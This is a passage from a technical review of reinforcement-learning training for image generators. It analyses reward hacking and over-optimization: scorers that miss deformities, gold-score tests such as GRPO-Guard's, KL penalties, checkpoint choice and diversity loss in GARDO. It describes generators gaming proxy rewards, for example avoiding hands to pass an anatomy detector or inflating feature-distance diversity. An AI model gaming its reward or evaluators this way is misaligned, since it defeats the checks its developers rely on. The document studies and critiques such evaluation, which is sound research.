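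This could mean that deformities raise the reward, so training makes them more common, or that they don't affect the reward, so training does nothing to remove them. The paper's benchmark results fit the second explanation better. On WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o rates the images, the small model's realism score rose from 0.355 to between 0.410 and 0.481, depending on the reward. On EvalAlign, which measures how faithful images are to reality, the small model started at 0.764 and ended between 0.756 and 0.784.

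The clearest harm came when Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 7-billion-parameter Janus-Pro. With HPS as the reward, its realism score on WISE fell from 0.547 to 0.475. Of the eight combinations of reward and model size, only this one had a drop in overall score on WISE, and only this one had a drop in overall score on another benchmark, LLM4LLM.

However, GPT-4o often misses deformities. For *MagicMirror*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had people label about 340,000 generated images for faults in anatomy, object shape and interaction. When they tested GPT-4o against such labels, it detected only 32% of the faulty images. The rise in realism may therefore reflect better color or texture, even if the deformities remain.

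### The test on 202 pairs

To test the scorers directly, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images. The images in each pair came from the same prompt, and people had judged one clean and the other deformed. A scorer received 1 point for scoring the clean image higher, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for scoring the deformed image higher. In one published example, the prompt was for rubber-soled shoes and a wooden chair. HPS gave the clean image 0.329 and the deformed one 0.336, while GDino and ORM each gave both images the same score.

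The results below include MANIQA, another scorer of technical quality, and ArtifactReward, a detector that Hong and colleagues built themselves.

| Scorer | Clean image higher | Tie | Deformed image higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
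| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| Aesthetic | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| MANIQA | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

A scorer that guessed at random would have an expected accuracy of 0.5, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{202}} \approx 0.035$$

Pure guessing would give an accuracy between 0.43 and 0.57 about 95% of the time. Both DeQA and HPS scored within that range, so the test provides no evidence that either responds to deformities.

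The aesthetic predictor is 2.4 standard errors below 0.5, which suggests that it slightly favors deformed images. This could still be chance, because if all eight existing scorers picked at random, at least one would be this far from 0.5 about 13% of the time. MANIQA is 3.0 standard errors below 0.5, which is harder to attribute to chance.

A tied pair always earns 0.5 and adds no randomness, so scorers with many ties are better judged only on the pairs they scored differently. UnifiedReward tied on 92 pairs and scored the clean image higher in 86 of the other 110, or 78%. Guessing would give an average of 55, with a standard deviation of about 5. GDino scored the clean image higher in 46 of 59 untied pairs and ORM in 39 of 53, also well beyond chance, even though their overall accuracies are close to 0.5. These three scorers apparently respond to some deformities, perhaps the ones that make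 an object hard to recognize, and give both images the same score in many or most of the other cases.

ImageReward is also clearly better than guessing, but it preferred the deformed image in 62 pairs, nearly a third of the total.

### What a flat curve is worth

Papers often offer a steady DeQA or aesthetic score as evidence that training has preserved image quality. Suppose that a share $q$ of a generator's images is deformed, and that clean and deformed images have average scores $\mu_c$ and $\mu_d$. The reported average is

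$$\bar{s} = (1-q)\,\mu_c + q\,\mu_d$$

so if the deformed share rises by $\Delta q$, the average falls by $\Delta q\,(\mu_c - \mu_d)$. If the scorer does not respond to deformities, $\mu_c - \mu_d$ is about zero and the curve stays flat however many there are.

The pair test gives a rough idea of how large the gap could be. If the score difference within a pair follows a normal distribution with mean $g$ and standard deviation $s$, the expected accuracy is $\Phi(g/s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. DeQA's accuracy implies $g \approx 0.04s$. If $s = 0.5$ on DeQA's five-point scale, a value chosen only for illustration, and the deformed share rises from 10% to 40%, the average DeQA score would fall by about 0.006. It would fall by about 0.03 if DeQA's accuracy were 0.58, the top of its 95% interval. That is half the 0.06 drop in Liu and colleagues' penalized GenEval run,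 which was small enough to be noise.

A flat DeQA curve is therefore good evidence that the images have not become blurred or noisy, but it is almost no evidence about deformities such as extra or missing fingers. A flat or rising aesthetic curve is no better as evidence about deformities, which might even have become more common. A large fall is still informative, because something must have caused it.

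ImageReward and UnifiedReward are better choices, but their average scores can mislead in another way. Both also respond to visual appeal and prompt match, which training often improves, and those gains can raise the average more than new deformities lower it.

### Other evidence about the scorers

DeQA did far better in a study of hands than in the pair test. For *HandEval*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025) collected 100 images of people from ten generators and had eight experts rate the hands. The experts' ratings had a rank correlation of 0.57 with DeQA's scores, 0.28 with ImageReward's, 0.06 with HPSv2's and 0.00 with PickScore's. The result for HPS agrees with the pair test.

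Pooling ten generators may explain much of the difference. A stronger generator probably makes both sharper pictures and better hands, so a scorer that responds only to sharpness would still correlate with hand quality. The experts rated the texture of the hands as well as their structure, and texture is closer to what DeQA was trained to score. The paired images in Hong and colleagues' test share a prompt and differ by design in whether they are deformed, so they test sensitivity to structure more directly. During reinforcement learning, sharpness and structure can change separately, so the correlation across generators may not hold for successive versions of one generator.

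DeQA might miss deformities partly because of how it was trained. You et al. found that its correlation with human ratings on PIPAL, a set of images processed by restoration models, was 0.50 when its training data contained no images of that kind and 0.72 when they were added. DeQA also condenses each image into 64 vectors before scoring it, which may lose small details. But the underlying network can do better with suitable training. *HandEval* fine-tuned the same network on pairs of good and bad hands, with extra information about joint positions, and reached a rank correlation of 0.66.

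Preference scorers seem to have a more general problem, which Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) call holistic bias in *An Evolutionary Agentic Approach for Open-ended Image Quality Perception*. A polished image gets a high score even for a quality it lacks. On images that people had rated for consistent lighting, ImageReward's scores correlated with the human ratings at −0.46, and HPSv2's at −0.26. A scorer could likewise give a high score to a figure with a malformed arm if the generator learns to light it dramatically.

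### How far the results carry over to flow models

The pair test evaluates the scorers, so its results should apply to any generator whose images have similar kinds of deformities. The training curves for Janus-Pro apply less directly to SD3.5-M and FLUX.1-dev, because Janus-Pro produces images in a different way and starts out producing more faulty ones. On an automated benchmark in *MagicMirror*, where a higher score means fewer faulty images, Janus-Pro scored 45.4, Stable Diffusion 3.5 54.8 and FLUX.1-dev 62.2.

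Flow models also produce deformed images. Human annotators for *MagicMirror* found faults in 37.0% of FLUX.1-dev's images and 58.5% of Stable Diffusion 3.5's, before any reinforcement learning on rewards like these. *Dual-Grained Policy Optimization for Hallucination Reduction in Flow-Based RL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning makes such faults worse in flow models. It attributes this partly to the training procedure, which explores too little and concentrates its feedback on local details. *ImageDoctor* (2025), which trained SD3.5-M with Flow-GRPO, found that a single score for the whole image is often too coarse to remove local flaws.

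Hong and colleagues chose the pairs and also proposed the detector that did best on them, which further limits what the test can show. Pairs with obvious deformities would make every scorer look better, while pairs in which the attractive image is deformed and the plain one is clean would make preference scorers look worse. Two hundred pairs, mostly for simple prompts, also can't show how the scorers handle crowds, distant figures or unusual poses.

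### ArtifactReward as a test and as a reward

ArtifactReward asks Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general multimodal language model, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts. Its score is the probability of the answer "no" relative to "yes":

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{no}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

Hong and colleagues used about 200 labeled images to optimize the wording of the question, without changing the model's weights. A program collected examples the model got wrong with the current wording, had a language model diagnose the errors and rewrite the question, and kept the versions with which the model best predicted the labels. One optimized question covers irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and excludes deliberate artistic styles.

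The paper describes no separate test set, so the accuracy of 0.80 may be somewhat too high. A question of a few dozen words is too short to encode the answers for 200 images, but choosing the best of many wordings still favors those that happen to suit the sample. The result is also surprisingly good for this model. In *MagicMirror*, Qwen2.5-VL-7B found only 36% of faulty images when asked for a verdict on each one. The pair test is easier in one respect, since the model can answer "no" to both images and still succeed if "yes" is slightly more probable for the deformed one. *ArtifactLens* (2026) also found that general models can detect artifacts after tuning on a few hundred labels, with the help of examples and a tool for zooming in.

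The ArtifactReward score did not rise meaningfully during the four original training runs, which supports the view that the usual rewards do little to remove deformities. Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to the training reward. When they combined it with HPS, the small model's faithfulness on EvalAlign rose from 0.757 to 0.930 and its realism on WISE rose from 0.452 to 0.576, but its aesthetic rating on WISE fell from 0.612 to 0.547.

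Once ArtifactReward is part of the reward, a rise in its score no longer shows that deformities have become rarer, since training would also favor images with deformities that Qwen2.5-VL-7B misses. The benchmarks provide a partial check, but their judges are also multimodal language models and may make some of the same mistakes. Because such a detector needs only a few hundred labels, researchers could easily build a second one for testing, preferably based on a different model and tuned on new images from the trained generator.

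In *Diagnose-to-Generate*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained the flow model FLUX.1-dev using a detector of structural faults as the reward. The share of images without a detected fault rose from 62.16% to 85.60%. The first figure is identical to FLUX.1-dev's score in *MagicMirror*, which used another detector, so this comparison needs some caution. To avoid relying only on the reward detector, they also used a separate one, HumanRefiner, which put the fault-free share at 42.2% before training and 74.8% after. In a blinded comparison, human raters preferred the trained model's images 82.5% of the time. Together, these results are much stronger evidence of better anatomy than the reward detector's score alone.

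A generator can also get an excellent anatomy score from a detector by avoiding difficult subjects such as hands. Wang, Hu and colleagues noticed that some generators hide hands or leave out the requested subject altogether, so their benchmark first checks that the subject is there. Li and colleagues also counted such images as failures.

Detectors may also miss faults that their designers did not anticipate. *StepX-OPD* (2026) points out that Hong and colleagues' list of failures does not include unrequested text. It describes an earlier case in which a generator trained on a multimodal model's judgments printed a garbled version of "six turtles" across a picture of eight turtles.

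## GRPO-Guard: following independent scores as training continues

Held-out quality can rise for several hundred training steps and then fall, so a single final score can't show whether training stopped before or after the peak. To find the peak, researchers track both the proxy reward and a "gold" score meant to measure the true aim throughout a run. If the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold score falls, training has gone too far, which is called over-optimization. This test comes from research on language models, where "gold" had a stricter meaning than it has for image generators.

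### A gold model that defines the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, wanted to measure this rise and fall precisely, but collecting enough human judgments was impractical. Instead of human judges, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and also scored its answers with the gold model.

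The proxy was trained on data labelled by the gold model, so the gold model's scores were correct by definition, and the proxy was wrong whenever the two disagreed. But the experiment does not directly show how people's opinions of the answers would have changed.

For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the optimized model and the initial one, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and the initial model scores zero. The curve peaks at a distance $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Substituting $k$ times that distance gives

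$$\frac{R(k\,d^*)}{R(d^*)} = k\,(1 - \ln k)$$

So the model keeps 89% of its best gain at 1.5 times the peak distance, 61% at twice the distance, and none at 2.7 times ($k = e$). Gao and colleagues also found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, which makes $d$ roughly proportional to the steps. A run that peaks at step 1,000 would therefore return to its starting score around step 2,700. If training stopped there, someone who scored only the first and last models would find no change in quality, even though quality was falling faster than at any earlier point.

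Image generators might not follow the same formula, but the general rise and fall does not seem limited to one training method. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that other researchers found it when they trained language models directly on preference data, without a reward model.

### A gold score made from other scorers

*GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to flow-matching models. Five of its authors had also worked on *Flow-GRPO*. Its main contribution is a fix to GRPO's clipping rule, which had failed to restrain updates towards high-scoring images. The paper uses the gold score to show what the fix achieves.

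Their gold score is the plain average of three scorers, each divided by its value for the base model:

$$G = \frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{\text{HPSv2}}{\text{HPSv2}_{\text{base}}} + \frac{\text{ImageReward}}{\text{ImageReward}_{\text{base}}} + \frac{\text{UnifiedReward}}{\text{UnifiedReward}_{\text{base}}}\right)$$

The base model therefore scores 1. All three scorers rate images made from the PickScore validation prompts, whatever the generator was trained on.

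Unlike Gao and colleagues' gold model, these scorers did not produce the labels used to train the proxy, and each makes errors. A clear fall in all three scores is a good warning. A rise is harder to interpret, since the images may have improved or may only have more of the features that all three models score highly. On their project page, Wang and colleagues equate the gold reward with "human-perceived quality", but three scoring models cannot guarantee that the two match.

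The equal weights also don't give the three scores equal influence on $G$. ImageReward has no natural zero, and its scores vary much more relative to their average than the other two do. In four of the five runs of ordinary GRPO in the table below, ImageReward accounts for between 59% and 66% of the change in $G$. The formula fails for a base model with a negative ImageReward, such as SD3.5-M without guidance, which scores −0.58. An improvement from there to 0.35 would give a ratio of −0.6 and count as a collapse. Wang and colleagues started from 1.06, so this problem doesn't affect their figures.

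For the GenEval and text-rendering runs, GRPO-Guard tracks a different gold score, PickScore, during training. It reports the composite $G$ when comparing the trained models.

### How far the gold score fell

The table compares ordinary GRPO with GRPO-Guard after the same number of training steps. On FLUX.1-dev, the ordinary method was DanceGRPO, which is similar to Flow-GRPO but starts every image in a group from the same noise.

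| Base model | Training reward | Steps | Reward before training | Reward after, ordinary / repaired | $G$ after, ordinary / repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | GenEval | 1,860 | 0.63 | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.84 / 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M | Text rendering | 480 | 0.58 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.88 / 0.99 |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | 1,020 | 21.5 | 23.1 / 23.3 | 1.16 / 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 1,260 | 0.63 | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.88 / 1.02 |
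| FLUX.1-dev | Text rendering | 540 | 0.60 | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 1.02 |

Ordinary GRPO lowered the gold score by between 4% and 16% in all four runs with a rule-based reward. PickScore also fell, from 21.5 to 20.4 in the GenEval run on SD3.5-M. That drop is about two thirds of the 1.6 points gained by training directly on PickScore. Text training also lowered the GenEval score, which it did not reward, from 0.63 to 0.52.

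These falls are measured from the base model, so if the gold score rose before it fell, the drop from its peak was larger. Wang and colleagues plot the decline but describe its start only in words. In their text-rendering samples, over-optimization begins "around the mid-training stage", after which lettering fills more and more of each picture. In a run of 480 steps, that would be around step 240.

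Comparing the methods at nearly equal reward is a good precaution, because a method that has learned less will usually have degraded its images less too. The precaution works less well near the reward's ceiling, where a generator may stay at 0.94 on GenEval for hundreds of steps while its images get worse. The final reward does not show how long it has been there. The ordinary runs also used a higher learning rate than the repaired ones, $3 \times 10^{-4}$ against $1 \times 10^{-4}$ on SD3.5-M. The two rates are not directly comparable because the repair changes the size of the gradients, but some of the difference in $G$ may come from tuning. Plotting the gold score against the proxy reward throughout training, as Gao and colleagues did, would make the comparison fairer.

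The repair nearly eliminated the loss in the text run on SD3.5-M, where $G$ ended at 0.99. In the GenEval run, it recovered less than a third of the loss. The repaired model still scored below the base model on all three gold scorers, so this run also counts as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' inequality.

### The missing KL penalty

None of the runs in the table used a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues had already found that training on GenEval or text rendering without one damages the images, and the falling gold scores confirm this with other prompts and partly different scorers. These runs do not test the penalty weight of 0.04 that Liu and colleagues recommend for these tasks.

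A rough comparison favors the penalty over the repair. Liu and colleagues' penalized model and the repaired but unpenalized model both reached 0.95 on GenEval, but the penalized model scored above the base model on ImageReward and UnifiedReward, while the repaired model scored below it on both. The comparison is only rough because the two groups used different prompts. Wang and colleagues looked for an alternative to the penalty because it slows training.

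The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* includes a text-rendering experiment with the penalty at 0.04, apparently added later at a reviewer's request. It reports that the penalty slowed Flow-GRPO considerably and that the repaired method did better than Flow-GRPO when both used it. The discussion ranks the methods but does not report whether penalized Flow-GRPO ever fell below the base model, which is the result needed to assess the claim of "very little reward hacking". It also omits PickScore training, where the recommended penalty is weakest.

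Studies disagree about whether a KL penalty does more than stop training early. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on the distance from the initial model. The penalty made the run settle at a shorter distance, much as early stopping would, though they warned that this result might be sensitive to their settings. Liu and colleagues conclude from their learning curves that the penalty is not equivalent to early stopping, because a penalized run can reach the same reward as an unpenalized one, with better images, if it trains for longer. The cleanest test would compare images from the penalized model with images from the first unpenalized checkpoint that matches its reward. The final unpenalized model is a poor substitute because it may have kept deteriorating after it reached that reward.

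### Why PickScore training looked harmless

After PickScore training, the gold score was 1.16 and all three components had risen. Wang and colleagues call the hacking under this reward "relatively minor", but they found clear signs of it in the images. People's faces were nearly identical across seeds, and their bodies had distorted proportions.

Some of the rise in $G$ is probably a real improvement, because the same model's GenEval score rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.67, and its text accuracy rose from 0.58 to 0.64. Both measures are rule-based and do not have the same biases as a preference scorer.

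Shared bias could well explain much of the rest, since the gold scorers have a lot in common with PickScore. If they overrate smooth skin and studio lighting as PickScore does, training on PickScore will raise all their scores. Suppose true quality fell by 0.05 on the gold scale while the shared bias added 0.21. $G$ would end at 1.16, the same as after a true improvement of 0.16, so the two cases could not be distinguished from the gold score alone.

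This gold score also could not easily detect the faults that Wang and colleagues saw. It averages the scores of single images, so repeating a face across images does not lower it, and all three scorers had missed many of the deformities in Hong and colleagues' test. Human comparisons would have been most useful here, but Wang and colleagues ran theirs on the GenEval and text-rendering models.

The run was also fairly short. The released Flow-GRPO model for PickScore, which ended up scoring below the base model on GenEval, was trained for about 4,000 updates with a KL penalty. Composition may improve during the first thousand steps of PickScore training and get worse later, but the two runs differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

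### How long the studies trained

Few studies track held-out scores throughout a run. *Flow-DPPO* (Ping, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does so while testing another replacement for the clipping rule. The replacement blocks an update once the generator has moved too far from its previous version. The table shows the paper's runs alongside those of other studies.

| Study | Generator | Length of training | Main evidence on held-out scores |
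|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | SD3.5-M | About 4,000 updates (PickScore) | Final scores, with sample images from during training |
| Hong and colleagues | Janus-Pro | About 3,000 steps; HPS curve ends at 1,200 | Curves |
| Wang and colleagues | SD3.5-M, FLUX.1-dev | 480 to 1,860 steps | Curves and final scores |
| *DiffusionNFT* | SD3.5-M | About 1,700 updates | Final scores |
| *V-GRPO* | SD3.5-M | 580 updates over five stages (550 in the first four) | Final scores |
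| Ping and colleagues | SD3.5-M, FLUX.1-dev, FLUX2-9B | Past epoch 500 in at least one setting | Curves and final scores |

The run lengths are only loosely comparable, because steps can differ in how many images they use and how much they change the network. Wang and colleagues tried TempFlow-GRPO's weighting of the updates on the text task. The reward rose faster, but the gold score began to decline much earlier. A run of 480 steps can therefore be short for one method and too long for another.

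Length matters most when the damage builds up slowly. Suppose that training removes 2% of a generator's remaining within-prompt diversity every 100 steps, and that the estimated change from the base model has a standard error of 4 percentage points. After $s$ steps the remaining share is

$$0.98^{\,s/100}$$

At step 300 the generator keeps 94% of its diversity. The 6% loss is only 1.5 standard errors, so a careful researcher would report no clear change. At step 1,000 it keeps 82%, and at step 3,000 only 55%. Reporting no clear change was reasonable at step 300 but would be badly wrong for a run ten times as long, even though the rate of loss was the same throughout. Real losses may speed up or level off, which is another reason to measure them instead of extrapolating from a short run.

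Measuring more often also helps, because a final score alone can't show a trend. If a researcher evaluated this generator every 100 steps up to step 1,000, with new images each time, a steady decline would be visible even though each difference between neighboring points was smaller than the noise.

### Which checkpoint to report

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the generator from some point in training. Stopping early and keeping a good checkpoint is sensible for anyone who wants to use the generator, but that checkpoint's scores are little evidence of how the training method behaves if training continues. If Hong and colleagues had published only a table of scores from step 1,200 of their HPS run, readers would not have known that the scores collapsed soon afterwards.

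Choosing a checkpoint by its score also biases that score upward. If ten checkpoints have equal true quality and each is evaluated with independent random error, the highest-scoring one will on average appear about 1.5 standard errors better than it is. A held-out scorer used to choose the checkpoint is therefore no longer fully held out, and researchers need another scorer, or new prompts and seeds, for the final evaluation.

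The choice of checkpoint can exaggerate a problem as easily as hide one. If the ordinary method is already getting worse, each additional step widens the gap between it and a more stable method. The five step counts in Wang and colleagues' comparison are all multiples of 60, which suggests that they saved or evaluated the models every 60 steps. The advantage of their fix might have been smaller at an earlier checkpoint and larger at a later one.

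### Longer held-out curves in Flow-DPPO

Ping and colleagues trained generators on GenEval2, a harder successor to GenEval, and tracked PickScore, HPSv2 and a CLIP score on unrelated prompts from the PickScore set. These held-out scores first rose under every method, then declined as training continued. Two of the three appear below, for the base models and for the trained models at the end of training. FLUX2-9B is a newer model with 9 billion parameters.

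| Generator | Method | GenEval2 | PickScore | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | Base model | 12.4 | 19.99 | 0.210 |
| SD3.5-M | Flow-GRPO | 56.6 | 19.33 | 0.206 |
| SD3.5-M | GRPO-Guard | 85.8 | 19.94 | 0.214 |
| SD3.5-M | Flow-DPPO | 78.9 | 20.45 | 0.253 |
| FLUX2-9B | Base model | 25.4 | 20.05 | 0.230 |
| FLUX2-9B | Flow-GRPO | 84.5 | 20.84 | 0.280 |
| FLUX2-9B | GRPO-Guard | 82.8 | 18.45 | 0.167 |
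| FLUX2-9B | Flow-DPPO | 85.1 | 21.27 | 0.285 |

When Flow-GRPO is used to train FLUX2-9B, the held-out scores peak during the run and then fall, though they finish above the base model's. A table of final scores would show only the improvement over the base model, so the curves are needed to see the decline.

GRPO-Guard did well on SD3.5-M and badly on FLUX2-9B, where HPSv2 ended 27% below the base model. On images for the GenEval2 prompts themselves, the same model's HPSv2 score fell by only 8%. The damage was much greater away from the training task, which supports the practice of testing on unrelated prompts. It also means that a method's good record on SD3.5-M and FLUX.1-dev does not guarantee the same result on another generator. (Ping and colleagues proposed the rival method, so they may have tuned GRPO-Guard less carefully than their own, although they say they followed its official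 recommendation for the clipping range.)

The early rise in these curves also calls for caution, because the SD3.5-M base model starts with an HPSv2 score of 0.210, whereas Wang and colleagues report 0.293 for the same model on the same prompts. The most likely reason is that Ping and colleagues ran it without classifier-free guidance. If so, part of the early gain is training making up for the missing guidance, and scores might rise little before declining if the model were run with guidance, as most people use it.

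The curves in *Flow-DPPO* are long enough to show both the rise and the fall. At least one run continued past epoch 500. Each epoch used 64 prompts with 16 images per prompt, so that run used more than half a million training images. Another run, which trained FLUX2-9B on several rewards at once with Flow-CPS, collapsed at epoch 480.

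## GARDO: measuring how much images for one prompt differ

A gold score does not detect a loss of variety, even over a long training run. In *GARDO*, He and colleagues also measured how far apart the images for each prompt were after training with a KL penalty, without one, and with the paper's own method, also called GARDO. Their results quantify a loss that *Flow-GRPO* could show only in sample images. The test is less independent for the GARDO method, because its training rewards a very similar distance.

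### Two ways to summarize the distances

The feature encoder in *GARDO* is DINOv3, a vision network that learned from images without labels. If $e_i$ is the vector of image $i$, the cosine distance between two images is

$$d_{ij} = 1 - \frac{e_i \cdot e_j}{|e_i|\,|e_j|}$$

which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. The mean pairwise distance $D$ is again the average over all pairs of images for a prompt. The nearest-neighbor distance belongs to a single image and is the distance to the most similar other image in the group:

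$$d_i = \min_{j \ne i} d_{ij}$$

Suppose a generator makes four pictures of a cat. Two are near-copies of a cat on a sofa and two are near-copies of a cat in a tree, with a distance of 0.02 within each pair and 0.60 between the pairs. The mean pairwise distance is

$$D = \frac{2 \times 0.02 + 4 \times 0.60}{6} \approx 0.407$$

Four quite different pictures, each 0.407 from every other, have the same mean distance. The nearest-neighbor distance separates the two sets: it is 0.02 for every image in the first and 0.407 for every image in the second. The second set gives a user four pictures to choose from, while the first in effect gives only two.

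The reason is that, for vectors scaled to length 1, the mean distance depends only on the length of their average $\bar{e}$:

$$D = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(1 - |\bar{e}|^2\right)$$

Any two arrangements whose average vectors have the same length get the same $D$, however the images cluster. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, give a more extreme example with 16 points in a square. Putting four identical points in each corner gives a mean distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while spreading the points over an even grid gives only 0.71.

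Nearest-neighbor distance fails in other cases. Mironov and Prokhorenkova compare two sets of 16 points. In the first, 15 of the points coincide, and in the second, eight different points each occur twice. The nearest-neighbor distances add up to 0.1 in the first set and 0 in the second, although the second is more varied. Nearest-neighbor distances also shrink as a group grows, since a larger group is more likely to contain a close match, whereas the expected mean pairwise distance stays the same. It makes sense to report both nearest-neighbor and mean pairwise distance.

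### Diversity before and after training

GARDO changes the GRPO training of SD3.5-M in several ways. It applies the KL penalty only to images whose reward looks suspicious, about 10% of each batch. It regularly replaces the reference model with a copy of the current generator. It also multiplies an image's advantage by the image's nearest-neighbor distance within the group of 24, provided that the advantage is positive:

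$$A_i^{\text{shaped}} = \begin{cases} A_i\, d_i & \text{if } A_i > 0 \\ A_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If two images both have an advantage of 1 and have nearest-neighbor distances of 0.20 and 0.02, the more unusual image gets ten times as much reinforcement. An image with a below-average reward gains nothing from being unusual. He and colleagues describe this as amplifying the advantages of diverse images, but distances between images for one prompt are usually well below 1, so the formula as written shrinks nearly every positive advantage and leaves negative ones unchanged.

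For the evaluation, they generated four images for each of the 200 DrawBench prompts, which gives six pairwise distances per prompt, and averaged the distances. The published values are evidently multiplied by 100. HPSv3 in the table below is a newer preference scorer from the same family as HPSv2.

| Training | Steps | Trained task | PickScore | CLIPScore | HPSv3 | Aesthetic | ImageReward | Diversity |
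|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SD3.5-M) | – | – | 22.40 | 28.2 | 9.70 | 5.07 | 0.83 | 21.84 |
| **GenEval reward** (base 0.63) | | | | | | | | |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 2,000 | 0.95 | 21.92 | 28.4 | 6.73 | 4.80 | 0.73 | 15.6 |
| Same, no standard deviation | 2,000 | 0.94 | 22.06 | 28.5 | 6.91 | 4.91 | 0.79 | 15.91 |
| Same, with $\beta = 0.01$ | 2,000 | 0.81 | 22.5 | 28.7 | 10.17 | 5.15 | 0.97 | 21.73 |
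| GARDO without diversity factor | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.1 | 28.6 | 8.61 | 5.01 | 0.90 | 19.98 |
| GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 22.34 | 29.4 | 9.27 | 5.09 | 0.95 | 24.95 |
| **Text-rendering reward** (base 0.58) | | | | | | | | |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 600 | 0.93 | 21.82 | 27.9 | 8.11 | 4.67 | 0.61 | 18.15 |
| Same, no standard deviation | 600 | 0.92 | 22.05 | 28.0 | 8.32 | 4.88 | 0.68 | 19.37 |
| Same, with $\beta = 0.01$ | 600 | 0.86 | 22.45 | 28.6 | 9.89 | 5.08 | 0.90 | 21.32 |
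| GARDO without diversity factor | 600 | 0.91 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.22 | 5.03 | 0.87 | 19.89 |
| GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 22.41 | 28.7 | 9.75 | 5.07 | 0.92 | 21.60 |
| GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 22.31 | 28.7 | 9.51 | 5.02 | 0.87 | 21.03 |

Training on GenEval without a KL penalty reduced the base model's diversity by 29% on prompts unrelated to the training task. HPSv3 also fell, from 9.70 to 6.73.

The third GenEval row is the closest to the measurement missing from *Flow-GRPO*. It is for a run that used a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 and a fixed reference model, and did not divide advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Diversity ended at 21.73, almost exactly where it started, and HPSv3 rose to 10.17. The penalty accounts for most of the preserved diversity, because removing the division by the standard deviation alone raised diversity only from 15.6 to 15.91.

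But this generator reached only 0.81 on GenEval, improving a little over half as much as the unpenalized one did in the same 2,000 steps. The result therefore shows that a penalized run can preserve its diversity while reaching 0.81, but not whether it can do so while reaching 0.95, the score that *Flow-GRPO* reported.

GARDO reached a GenEval score of 0.95 with a diversity of 24.95, 14% above the base model's. Without the diversity factor, it reached the same score with a diversity of 19.98, about 9% below the base model's, so the factor accounts for the whole reported increase.

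Between steps 600 and 1,400 of the text-rendering runs, GARDO's text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96 while its diversity fell from 21.60 to 21.03. HPSv3, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic score also fell, as did the GenEval score, from 0.65 to 0.60. Each change is small, and most of the scores come from the same images, so noise could explain much of this. If diversity kept falling at the same rate, it would be about 12% below the base model by step 4,000, roughly the length of the PickScore run in *Flow-GRPO*. Two checkpoints are too few to establish a rate, but the decline is a reason to measure diversity in longer runs.

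The increase in diversity did not carry over when He and colleagues combined GARDO with another training algorithm, DiffusionNFT. After 400 steps, the generator reached 0.95 on GenEval and beat the base model on all five quality scores, with HPSv3 at 12.17, but its diversity was 14.57, a third below the base model's. This was still the highest diversity among the DiffusionNFT runs. The others scored between 11.78 and 13.87, the highest of these being ordinary DiffusionNFT with a KL penalty of 0.04, which had fallen to 13.87 by the time it reached 0.72 on GenEval.

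### When the test reuses the training signal

The rise from 19.98 to 24.95 would be stronger evidence if the test had nothing to do with the training. The appendix to *GARDO* confirms that DINOv3 supplies the vectors for both. Training rewards the nearest-neighbor distance and the evaluation reports the mean pairwise distance, but an image's average distance from the others can never be less than its smallest one, so

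$$D \ \ge\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

Training that raises the nearest-neighbor distances also raises the lower bound on the test score. A generator could therefore score well by learning variations that change DINOv3's features a lot but that people hardly notice. The rule about positive advantages helps only to the extent that the proxy reward is reliable. GenEval doesn't score the background, so an image with the right objects in front of an odd smear can have a positive advantage, and the smear may well increase its distance from the other images.

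GARDO's extra diversity evidently generalizes to new prompts, since DrawBench's prompts differ from those used in training. It probably also generalizes to new starting noise. The images in a training group start from the same noise and differ only because the sampler adds more noise along the way, while the test images for a prompt presumably start from different noise. Only a measurement with another encoder can show whether the extra diversity is specific to DINOv3.

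The quality scores have a similar problem. GARDO decides which images receive the KL penalty by comparing the proxy reward with the aesthetic score and ImageReward. If $w(x)$ is the share of the other images in the batch that image $x$ beats on a given scorer, its uncertainty is

$$\mathcal{U}(x) = w_{\text{proxy}}(x) - \frac{w_{\text{aesthetic}}(x) + w_{\text{ImageReward}}(x)}{2}$$

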